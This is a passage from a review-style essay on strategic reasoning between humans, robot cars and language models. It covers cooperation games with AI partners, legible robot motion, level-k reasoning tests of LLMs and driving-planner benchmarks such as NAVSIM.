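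Among deciders, 79% expected a human partner to trust them and 83% expected an AI to. Once trusted, 75% repaid a human but only 34% repaid an AI. People also cooperated less with the AI than with a human (56% against 69%) in Chicken, which has the same basic structure as the merging game. In Stag Hunt, where a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating, the difference was small and not significant. In another of the games, people who exploited a kind partner felt less guilty when the partner was an AI. These results suggest that people cooperated less with AIs because they were more willing to exploit them, rather than because they distrusted them.

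A correct estimate of *q*, the probability the driver assigns to the robot merging, can therefore still lead to a wrong prediction of what she will do. Suppose a driver in the merging game feels guilty about making another person wait, which lowers her payoff for going first from 3 to 1. She then yields to a human driver if she thinks the probability that he will merge is above about 0.045. She feels no guilt toward a robot, so her threshold for yielding to it is still 0.125. If she thinks the other car has a 0.1 probability of merging, she yields to a human driver but holds her speed against a robot.

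Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game deciders, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game deciders, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
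| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. There is fairly good evidence that the countries differ, but weaker evidence that Japan has no such exploitation, since the ten-point gap among Japanese deciders could be real but too small for this sample to confirm.

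The stakes in these games were a few dollars at most, and an AI has no use for money. In a follow-up, the AI's earnings went to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. These experiments don't show whether drivers would take into account that a robot car may have a passenger who is late for work.

### Talking first

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the other player earned none.

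Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to the AI, and in 84% when they could chat with it once before the game. Letting them chat before every round added less than one percentage point. The AI cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games, with or without chat, so the chat mainly changed the participants' behavior.

Exploiting the partner is less tempting here because the partner can retaliate. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for good. Against this partner, a player earns 150 points on average by always cooperating and 105 by always defecting. Someone who understands that the AI plays roughly like this should cooperate out of self-interest. The low cooperation rate without chat suggests that many people did not know what to expect from the AI.

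With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The human pairs played at a different university and had shorter chats. Anwar and Georgalos also didn't test human pairs without chat, so their study can't show whether chat removed a reluctance to cooperate with machines or these participants never had one.

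### What people expect of automated cars

Pedestrians seem to expect automated cars to give way. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews studies in which people expected fully automated cars to yield more readily than human drivers, or to always stop for them. One of the studies linked this belief to riskier behaviour. Another, conducted on real roads, found no discernible difference in how pedestrians behaved around fully automated and human-driven cars. People's stated expectations are therefore an unreliable guide to how they will cross the road.

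There is similar evidence for drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, and a field experiment in which they also accepted smaller gaps. The experimenters attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. Following distances alone can't establish that, because a car that brakes more smoothly is also easier to follow closely.

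If a car always yields, people have every reason to go first. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a real automated vehicle and human subjects to test a model in which the car sometimes does not yield. The car accepts a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well, which suggested that they were avoiding the discomfort as well as the collision. The experiment had safety constraints that a street does not, so people may have worried less about being hit.

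### Legible motion

A robot can also shape what people believe about it by how it moves. This may be worth the effort, because in a shared-kitchen experiment cited in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025), people's understanding of the AI mattered more to the team's results than the AI's own theory of mind.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a movement legible if an observer can quickly tell from it what the robot's goal is. They assume that she expects robots to move efficiently, so she finds a goal less likely the more wasteful the movement would be as a way of reaching it:

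P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) exp(-[c(path so far) + c*(here, G) - c*(start, G)])

P(G) is the probability she gave goal G before the robot moved, c is the cost of a path, and c* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The bracket is the extra cost of going this way if G is the goal. The legibility of the whole movement is the average probability she gives to the robot's true goal, G_R:

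legibility = ∫ P(G_R | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, since early understanding is more useful.

Suppose the robot on the ramp intends to merge, and that merging and waiting would each cost 10 from where it starts. On the usual line, its cost by the halfway point is 5, and it needs at least 5 more to merge or 5.5 more to wait. Compared with the original 10, the extra cost is 0 for merging and 0.5 for waiting. If the robot moves towards her lane early, its cost so far is 5.3, and it needs 5.2 more to merge or 7.2 more to wait, so the extra costs are 0.5 and 2.5.

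| Driver's probability of a merge beforehand | After the usual line | After moving over early |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% |

The early move has a path cost 0.5 above the minimum. In the merging game, the driver yields when her probability of a merge is above 12.5%. A driver who started at 50% would have yielded anyway, so the early move is unnecessary. It persuades a driver who started at 5% to yield, but a driver who is almost certain that robot cars wait will still hold her speed. To choose its path well, the robot needs to know what people believe about robot cars before it moves.

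Legible motion differs from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. In this example, the early move is more legible but less predictable than the usual line. A planner also has to limit its detours, or it may choose ever larger ones for small gains in clarity.

### Strategies that people can learn

Legible motion makes one intention clear in one encounter. People who meet the same system repeatedly also learn its habits. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies inferability, or how easily others can learn such habits, in a repeated Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a strategy that may involve chance, and the follower estimates it from the leader's past actions.

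In their example, a car has the right of way and a pedestrian wants to cross. The car's payoff comes first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | -8, 1 |

If the pedestrian waits and the car stops, she crosses legally. If she steps out, she gets across but risks a fine, and a car that was going to proceed has to make an emergency stop. Let s be the probability that the car stops. Waiting is worth 2s points to her on average and stepping out is worth 1, so she waits if s is above 0.5. If she knows s, the car does best by stopping just over half the time, which earns it almost 1 point per encounter.

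A pedestrian who has to learn s from experience will often get it wrong. After a single encounter, she acts as if the car always stops or always proceeds, depending on what it did. The table gives the car's expected payoff if she expects it to do what it did in most of the encounters she has seen.

| Probability of stopping | She knows it | She has seen 1 encounter | She has seen 5 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
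| 0.51 | 0.98 | -1.42 | -1.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | -0.80 | -0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | -0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car that would do best against a fully informed pedestrian does worst while she is still learning how it behaves. Unless the two will meet many times, it makes sense to give up some of that theoretical payoff so that the car is easier to understand.

Karabag and colleagues call the difference between the leader's payoff with full information and its payoff at encounter k the inferability gap. For a follower who chooses by the quantal response formula, with payoffs scaled to a range of 1, they prove that

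gap at encounter k ≤ λ n √m ν / (4√(k - 1)), where ν = √(Σ x_i(1 - x_i))

Here x_i is the probability that the leader takes action i, m and n are the numbers of actions the leader and the follower can choose from, and λ is the follower's precision. The randomness of the strategy, ν, is zero for a leader that always takes the same action, so there is no gap after the first encounter. For any other leader, halving the bound takes about four times as many encounters. A more precise follower can make the gap larger, because she reacts more sharply to small errors in her estimate.

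Inferability matters most when the leader's and follower's interests partly overlap. If their interests almost coincide, the leader has a predictable strategy that is nearly as good as its best one. If their interests are almost opposed, the leader has a strategy under which the follower's mistakes can only help the leader.

Karabag and colleagues then tested the idea with 24 people aged 19 to 31 in a driving simulator with a wheel and pedals. Each participant tried to turn left at a T-junction as an automated car approached on the through road. The payoffs matched those in the pedestrian example, with the participant choosing whether to stop. Of the six types of car, three stopped less than half the time (with probability 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4) and three stopped more often than not (0.6, 0.75 or 0.9). Each participant met two types, 15 times each, and before every encounter estimated the chance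 that the car would stop.

Most participants started with an estimate of 50%. Their estimates quickly approached the truth for the 0.1 and 0.9 cars and varied more for the less predictable ones. Final confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was not a reliable sign of predictability. It was 4.28 for the 0.9 car, 3.77 for the 0.6 car, 4.14 for the 0.4 car and 3.71 for the 0.25 car.

Against fully informed drivers, the 0.6 car would have earned 0.8 points per encounter, the most of the six. Against the participants, it lost points on average and did worse than the 0.75 and 0.9 cars. It also did worse than a car that always stopped, which would have earned zero. This agrees with the theory, although only about eight people met each type. The cars that stopped less than half the time did better than they would have against informed drivers, because participants stopped for them more often than was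 in the participants' own interest.

### Whether an AI should correct beliefs that favour it

Those last cars benefited from being misunderstood. There is an argument that an AI should correct a false belief about itself even when it benefits from that belief. People decide what to do partly based on what they believe about the machine, so a false belief can lead them to choices that leave them worse off. The AI or its maker is well placed to know that the belief is false and to correct it, and should do so if the correction does no greater harm.

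How much people lose by misjudging an AI varies a great deal. The students who overestimated the language models lost nothing. In the simulator, a driver who stops for the car that itself stops 10% of the time expects 0.2 points instead of 1, but she raises the car's expected payoff from -7.2 to 1.8. Two participants kept believing that this car stopped more than half the time, and the car gained far more from such mistakes than they lost. The total payoff is therefore higher if they stay mistaken, so the case for correcting them has to rest on something else, such as their right to make an informed choice or the trust they would lose if they found out.

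Giving people accurate information about an AI also doesn't always correct their beliefs about it. The students who overestimated ChatGPT and Claude knew which systems they were playing. Ferraz and Houf's "AI trained to play optimally" had learned from records of human play, with extra weight on successful choices. The description was true of its training, but a reader could easily have thought it meant the AI would play optimally, which was not guaranteed. Telling people how an AI will behave, and then having it behave that way, looks more promising. The chats with GPT-5.2 are some evidence for this, though that AI was already cooperative and had nothing awkward to disclose.

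The most serious objection to telling people the truth about an AI is that they may exploit it. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may take advantage of AI more readily if companies and lawmakers advertise it as benevolent by default. They also discuss letting machines pass as human to gain cooperation, but note that this could backfire if people began to suspect one another of being machines. However, a car that always yields can be exploited because of its policy, and people will discover that policy even if no one announces it. Its makers could instead choose a policy that still works when everyone knows it, as Soni and Fox tried to do.

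The argument for correcting a person's mistaken belief about an AI is strongest when the mistake puts her in danger and weakest when it changes nothing that matters to her. A pedestrian who thinks a car will always stop may step in front of one that won't, though her trust may be good for the maker's sales. A system that maximises its own payoff will make itself understood when its interests overlap enough with hers, but it has no reason to do so when it gains from her mistake, so any duty to correct her has to come from its designers or the law. Ferraz and Houf point out that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but leaves open what else they should be told about it.

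## How deeply language models reason about other players

The students who guessed zero against ChatGPT and Claude greatly overestimated how far those models would reason. Measuring how far a model can reason takes several tests, because it may manage one part of the task but not another. If a robot at the on-ramp is told that a driver is at level 2, it only has to work out that she will hold her speed and that it should wait. If it isn't told her level, it also has to infer it from her driving so far. And if the next driver is at level 1, it has to notice the difference and merge.

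In an early study, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Lee and Kader (2024) tested six models on the guessing game and the 11-20 game. All six could pick the best number when told what the others had chosen, but when they had to predict those choices, most played at lower levels than people usually do. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step before answering, was the exception and outperformed people in most of the tests.

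### Opponents of known and unknown depth

The ring game from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* is one of four that Zhang and Sarkar gave to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They adapted the other three from well-known games so that levels 0 to 10 all choose different numbers:

- In the modified 11-20 game, players choose from 50 to 70 and earn that number, plus 24 for being exactly two below the opponent or 8 for being exactly one below. The levels choose 70, 68, 66 and so on.
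- In the all-pay auction, players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids. The levels bid 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- In the Nash demand game, each player demands between 1 and 20 from a pot of 20. If the demands fit, both players get what they asked for. If not, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. The levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on.

In one condition, the prompt stated how deeply the model's opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the depth. Opponents reasoned at levels 0 to 9, and the target level was one higher, from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model chose the exact number corresponding to the target level.

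| Model | 11-20, told | 11-20, inferred | Auction, told | Auction, inferred | Demand, told | Demand, inferred | Ring, told | Ring, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 41.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 2.5 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 86.5 | 0.5 | 86.7 | 55.0 |

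Three of the models did well when told the opponent's depth. Sonnet did not, but it came within one level of the target in at least 91% of trials in every game. Beyond a target depth of 4, it usually stopped one step short. The best responses it wrote out were mostly correct, so its mistake was in the number of steps. The prompt's wording also changes at that point, from a description such as "a basic strategic thinker" to a numbered level, so the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and wording.

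When the models had to infer their opponents' depth of reasoning from records of play, accuracy fell sharply in the auction and the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that the models find this much harder than reasoning from a description, but much of the drop may come from the scoring. The opponents in the records chose by the quantal response formula, so they often chose a number other than the one their level prescribes. Zhang and Sarkar counted a reply as correct only if it was the best response to the prescribed number, but a player who wants the highest payoff should respond to all the choices in the record.

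The formula also gives the expected make-up of each record, from which the best reply follows. For a level-3 opponent, with the least noisy of the three settings that the study used (the one in the table above), the results are:

| Game | Opponent's level-3 choice | Its share of the record | Reply the study counts as correct | Reply with the highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-20 | 64 | 95% | 62, earning 84.8 | 62, earning 84.8 |
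| Auction | 3 | 63% | 4, earning 5.0 | 5, earning 5.9 |
| Demand | 17 | 44% | 16, earning 5.7 | 13, earning 9.4 |

A model that played well would therefore score well in the 11-20 game but miss by one level in the auction and by several in the demand game. The models' answers fit this pattern. In the auction, between 64% and 72% of their answers were exactly one level off, while in the demand game very few were within one level. The ring game's records are clear for some opponents and noisy for others, and accuracy there was in between.

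Given this, two other apparent failures may not be failures. With a target depth of 10 in the 11-20 game, the models usually identified the opponent correctly but chose 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Against that opponent's record, 70 earns 70 points and 50 earns about 68. With a target depth of 1, the models reasoned several levels too deep, but the level-0 opponents in these records chose at random. In the auction, the best bid against a random bidder is 10, while the study accepted only a bid of 1.

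The study is good evidence that these models can reason through many steps when they know how many to take. It also suggests that they can recognise an opponent's level from a fairly clear record. It does not show that they respond badly to what they infer.

### Static and adaptive players

A model that reasons deeply may still play at the same depth against everyone. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models do this because they retrieve a habit for each type of game instead of working out what the current one requires. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in the two-thirds guessing game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player therefore earns the most by contributing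 nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Larger models reason more deeply | Mostly supported. Guesses tended to fall with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model guessed 44.4. In the public goods game, larger models adjusted more to what others gave. |
| A model keeps its level throughout a repeated game | Supported, according to Teo. Average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every size, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. |
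| A model responds to the type of game but not to its place in it | Supported. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but almost never cut its contribution in an announced last round. |
| Instruction tuning raises the opening level but leaves later play alone | Half supported. Tuned models opened higher, but their later play changed too. |
| More random sampling spreads choices around one level without adding others | Supported. |
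| Storing the model at lower numerical precision changes nothing | Supported on average. One small model guessed about 0.9 at four bits and 44.5 at eight. |

Play in the announced last round is the best evidence for static play, because a player who reasons backwards from the end has an obvious reason to stop contributing then. The steady contributions are weaker evidence because each group consisted of copies of one model, and an agent that revised its beliefs and matched the others' average would also hold steady if the others did. The largest model's guess of 44.4 need not mean shallow reasoning either. It is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps down from the top of the scale rather than starting at 50.

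These are small, old models, and Teo notes that larger ones in another benchmark did defect in the last round. Newer models also seem better at adapting to opponents. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) still found that reasoning models did well when the best move was obvious but struggled to infer and adapt to an opponent's strategy. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found otherwise for GPT-5. Their test was 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the usual names, against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2.

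GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against all three programs, and it did better the deeper the program reasoned. People did slightly worse against deeper programs, and DeepSeek did much worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted a model of changing beliefs to the players' choices. According to this model, GPT-5 tended to play one level above its opponent against all three programs, while people clearly did so only against the level-0 program.

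The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because each person faced all three programs in turn, whereas each run of GPT-5 faced only one. The researchers combined separate runs into one "participant" for the analysis. GPT-5 could therefore find the right depth of reasoning from a fresh start, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would change that depth if its opponent changed halfway through.

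The estimated levels are also less certain than the scores. The main analysis of levels excluded the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model showed no dominant belief about the opponent, and playing at the right level was only weakly related to scoring well. Xie and colleagues point out that the account that best fits the language model's choices may not describe how it computed them.

### From observation to belief to action

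A model can lose a game by misjudging its opponent or by failing to act on a correct judgement. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tries to separate these failures in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who picked each action with a fixed, hidden probability. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates this probability from the model's internal activity. They also asked the model for its own estimate.

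The probe's estimates were more accurate than those the models stated, and the models made poor use of both. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by best-responding to the probe's estimate than it did. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. One reason was a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but was much less reliable when the best response was B.

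The probe may be detecting a stored history of play rather than a belief the model has formed about its opponent. A similar formula trained only on the record of play estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well. However, the models were no better at acting on the beliefs they stated than on those the probe attributed to them, so the evidence for a gap between belief and action does not come from the probe alone.

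In early rounds, Llama's internal estimates of its opponent's type changed in response to new observations by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. In later rounds, they changed too little.

A model could also play well without an accurate belief about its opponent. In one version of the game, the models knew only that the opponent had one of two sets of payoffs. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, even though its estimate of the opponent's type was least accurate in this version. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions, as the fleet of robot cars in the first section responded to its log of merges.

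The three models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, formed more accurate beliefs and showed little of the letter bias. Their beliefs still became less responsive over time, though more slowly. Newer models have narrowed the gap between belief and action, at least in very simple games. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, would have gained by best-responding to its own stated belief in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

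### Memorised games and faulty scores

Textbooks and research papers have discussed the classic games for decades, so a model may know the answers from its training data. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* by removing the names and stories. They asked a 9-billion-parameter model that solved textbook games perfectly to find equilibria in random tables of payoffs. With four attempts at each game, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Choosing every action equally often would have come close in 18%, 4% and 4%. Showing the model three solved examples cut its success with two actions to 10%.

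The model could learn the calculation, though. After training on solved games with two and three actions, it came close in 61% of the five-action games. This is strong evidence that a small model's textbook scores can come from memory, but weaker evidence about larger models. When told the opponent's reasoning depth, Qwen and DeepSeek chose correctly about 86% of the time in the new ring game. Neither memory nor a simple subtraction rule can easily explain that result, since the game is new and the rule fails in it from level 4 onwards.

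*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues against memorisation, using tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that models met situations that no earlier tournament could have contained, had distinct styles and explained their moves. The new situations are the best of these arguments, since a style could come from training. But models could also handle new situations using simpler methods. In a repeated guessing game, the average guess may fall by a similar proportion each round, and a model could predict the next average by continuing the trend, without thinking about the other players. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) argues that earlier tests measure whether models play strategically but don't isolate how they do it. It suggests varying how much the players' decisions depend on one another and what feedback they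 receive.

Some scores are also wrong because of mistakes in the software or the analysis. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked 1,855 interactions from their earlier study. A limit on answer length had made some models return nothing, and the software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. The earlier paper had also compared bluffing with a supposed equilibrium rate of 34%, but in the game the models played, a player with a value low enough to bluff should do so two-thirds of the time. After they fixed these and other errors, a simple estimate of how often each model bluffs predicted its choices at least as well as any equilibrium they tested.

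### Questions about stories

Many tests of theory of mind have the model answer questions about a story instead of playing a game. Suppose Ann sees a robot car stop on a ramp and looks away before it moves off again. One question is whether Ann thinks the car is moving. A harder question is what her passenger, who saw her look away, thinks Ann believes. Higher-order questions add more layers of belief.

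A model could answer both questions about Ann correctly and still merge at the wrong moment, because answering questions is different from playing. When answering, the model is told who saw what, whose belief matters and how many layers to consider. Nothing happens to it if it is wrong, and Ann doesn't react to its answer. A player has to infer what the others know from their actions, decide how many layers are worth considering, and use the result to choose a move, while the others may be adapting to that move.

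Familiar stories raise the same problem as familiar games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun recount that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, but that another researcher made models fail by slightly changing such stories. Later question sets cover more situations, but they still test whether a model understands mental states, not whether it can use that understanding against an opponent.

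### What a model's stated reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose, and this text may show how deeply they reason. Zhang and Sarkar had another model extract each player's stated belief about its opponent and compared it with the player's choice. When the opponent's depth was known, the belief and the choice nearly always implied the same level. This makes the text useful for finding mistakes, such as Sonnet's missing step. But the comparison left out answers whose level was unclear, so it probably overstates the agreement.

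Agreement also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the choice. Zhang and Sarkar cite studies in which models relied on information that their explanations never mentioned, or explained answers they had already settled on. When the models had to infer the depth, they were 5 to 21 percentage points more accurate in trials where they wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice. Such reasoning may help, but the scoring rewarded replies to an opponent who follows the level-k model exactly, so it favoured this reasoning even where responding to the whole record would have earned a higher payoff.

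Prompting a model to think about its opponent can help even when its predictions are inaccurate, as an experiment by Sohail and colleagues shows. The model played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the employee would react to its past choices. Asking models to predict the employer's move before choosing raised the earnings of all three models tested with and without this request. With the request, GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and its predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and those of Gemini 2.0 Flash were worse, but both models still earned more. Without the request, DeepSeek had shirked in nearly every round, which made it easy to anticipate, so part of the benefit may have come from varying its play.

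## Evidence from driving

Some language models in the previous section earned more after trying to predict their opponent, even though their predictions were poor. In driving, too, good predictions and good results can each occur without the other. Coordination in the merging game improves when one car more often goes first while the other makes room, and when the cars less often crash or both slow down. A robot that gets its way more often has gained influence, but coordination may not have improved.

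A direct test would compare two robot cars that have the same sensors, goals and candidate moves but differ in whether they model how drivers respond to them. Both would meet real drivers many times, since people may change their responses as they learn, and the researchers would record delays and collisions for the robot cars and the human drivers. Each easier test has a limitation. Recorded traffic shows how people responded to one another, but not how they would respond to the robot. Simulated drivers can respond to the robot, but their responses come only from their rules or training data. A driving simulator uses real people, but they don't face the risk of injury that they would on the road.

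### Predicting recorded drivers

Schwarting and colleagues modelled drivers' motives as well as their strategies in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). According to *RACE-SM* (2024), they used social value orientation in a game-theoretic planner, both to control the car and to estimate other drivers' intentions. Social value orientation is an angle describing how a person weighs her own payoff against someone else's. At 0 degrees she cares only about her own, and at 45 degrees she weighs the two equally.

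In the merging game, a driver at 45 degrees acts on the sum of the two payoffs in each cell. She yields when *q*, her probability that the robot will merge, is above 4/49, or about 0.08. A selfish driver's threshold is 0.125. If both drivers put *q* at 0.1, the 45-degree driver yields and the selfish driver holds her speed.

*An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) cites research in which adding this angle to a game-theoretic driver model significantly improved predictions of where human drivers would go. This suggests that drivers differ in how much they care about others, and a planner could use that difference. It provides little evidence about recursive reasoning, because the angle changes what a driver wants, not how many steps ahead she thinks. Also, most traffic recordings show drivers interacting with other people, and the experiments in which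 people exploited cooperative machines suggest that some drivers would treat a robot differently.

### A benchmark with replayed traffic

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests planners on about 12,000 short scenes from recorded traffic. The planner receives sensor data from the start of a scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path while all other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The score for each scene is

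score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car is ever about to hit something, and C measures comfort. Researchers usually multiply the average score by 100. The people who drove the recorded cars score about 95.

A planner cannot influence other drivers in NAVSIM, because their cars follow recorded movements. Suppose that in one recording the original driver waited on the ramp and the driver beside him held her speed. A robot that merges in this scene collides with her car, though she might have yielded to it on a real road. In another recording, the original driver merged and she yielded. A robot that waits here gets no credit for letting her go first, because her car slows down anyway. In both scenes the robot does best by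 copying the original driver. NAVSIM therefore tests how well a planner forecasts and imitates, but not whether it can negotiate with another driver over who goes first.

*BLUE* (2026) adds that NAVSIM does not model long interactions or errors that build up over time. The benchmark's creators found that its scores agree fairly well with those from simulations in which the planner keeps replanning, but by default the other cars in those simulations also followed their recorded paths.

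ReWAM, the world model with level-k reasoning, scores 90.6 on NAVSIM. Ma and colleagues built it on DriveLaW, which scores 89.1, and the next best planner in their comparison scores 90.4. But their comparison leaves out stronger planners. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists seven that score above 90.6. One of them, DrivoR, generates candidate paths and picks the one that it predicts the benchmark will score highest, without modeling how other drivers reason. It scores 93.1, or 94.6 with extra training data, so a planner can come close to the human score on NAVSIM without level-k reasoning. The gap doesn't show that level-k reasoning is useless, because DrivoR has the advantage of training on the scoring rule, whereas ReWAM learns by imitating people.

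Ma and colleagues also varied ReWAM's depth of reasoning. It scores 90.03 with one level, 90.48 with two, 90.55 with three, and 90.64 with either four or five. With one level, ReWAM already beats DriveLaW by about 0.9 points. Adding levels raises the lead to about 1.5, and most of that gain comes from the second level. Extra training may explain some of the gain, because each deeper model started from the finished one-level model and then trained further. ReWAM also receives the current states of up to ten nearby road users from the dataset's annotations, which may have helped at every level.

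They then sorted the scenes by how strongly the cars' paths interacted, and compared ReWAM with DriveLaW and with another planner, DiffusionDrive.

| Interaction | Share of scenes | ReWAM's score | Gain over DriveLaW | Gain over DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 89.9 | 1.52 | 2.86 |
| Weak | 15.2% | 90.9 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| Medium | 15.2% | 92.3 | 0.60 | 2.77 |
| Strong | 10.6% | 92.4 | 1.93 | 2.26 |
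| Critical | 4.6% | 88.7 | 4.59 | 2.54 |

Ma and colleagues take this as strong support for modelling how drivers respond to one another. The gain over DriveLaW is largest in the critical scenes, but it is smaller in scenes with medium interaction than in scenes with none. The gain over DiffusionDrive is slightly smaller in critical scenes than in scenes without interaction. Scenes without interaction account for 0.83 points of the overall gain over DriveLaW, more than half, while critical scenes account for 0.21.

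ReWAM avoids more collisions than DriveLaW in the critical scenes. Its collision score is 96.9 against DriveLaW's 94.2, a difference equivalent to about 15 of the 553 scenes. This is a useful skill, but it isn't evidence of coordination, because the other cars were replayed and could not react to ReWAM.

### Simulated drivers who react

In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) found that popular traffic simulators typically replay recordings or control the other cars with simple rules. Benchmarks also vary between these two approaches.

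| Benchmark | How the other cars move | Whether they react to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | They repeat a recording | No |
| nuPlan, non-reactive | They repeat a recording | No, but the planner can replan |
| nuPlan, reactive | They follow a rule for keeping a gap to the car ahead | Only when it is in their way |
| nuPlan with learned traffic | A neural network imitates human drivers | Yes, as far as the network has learned to |
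| HUGSIM | The simulator updates them after each of the planner's moves | Yes |

The gap-keeping rule is a poor model of the driver in the merging game. A car that follows it has no *q*. It slows down for a robot already in front of it but does not slow down in anticipation of a merge.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR, their iterated best-response planner, with replayed, rule-based and learned traffic. Their most informative comparison is with SPDM, the rule-based planner that supplies BIBeR's candidate paths. When SPDM chooses among those paths itself, it assumes that every other car keeps its current speed whatever the robot does. The two planners therefore differ mainly in whether they model the other drivers' responses.

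| Scenes | Other cars | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | Rule-based | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Lane changes | Learned | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Hard scenes | Rule-based | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Hard scenes | Learned | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Random scenes | Rule-based | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Random scenes | Learned | 89.5 | 86.5 |

BIBeR beats SPDM most clearly in lane changes among learned traffic, by 6.6 points. It loses by 2.9 points in the same lane changes among rule-based cars, and it also loses in random scenes with both kinds of traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that rule-based cars move much as SPDM assumes and that BIBeR's forecasting network predicts them badly. When they first discarded the candidate paths that looked bad under SPDM's assumption, BIBeR beat SPDM among rule-based cars too, by about half a point in lane changes and random scenes and by 2.3 points in hard scenes.

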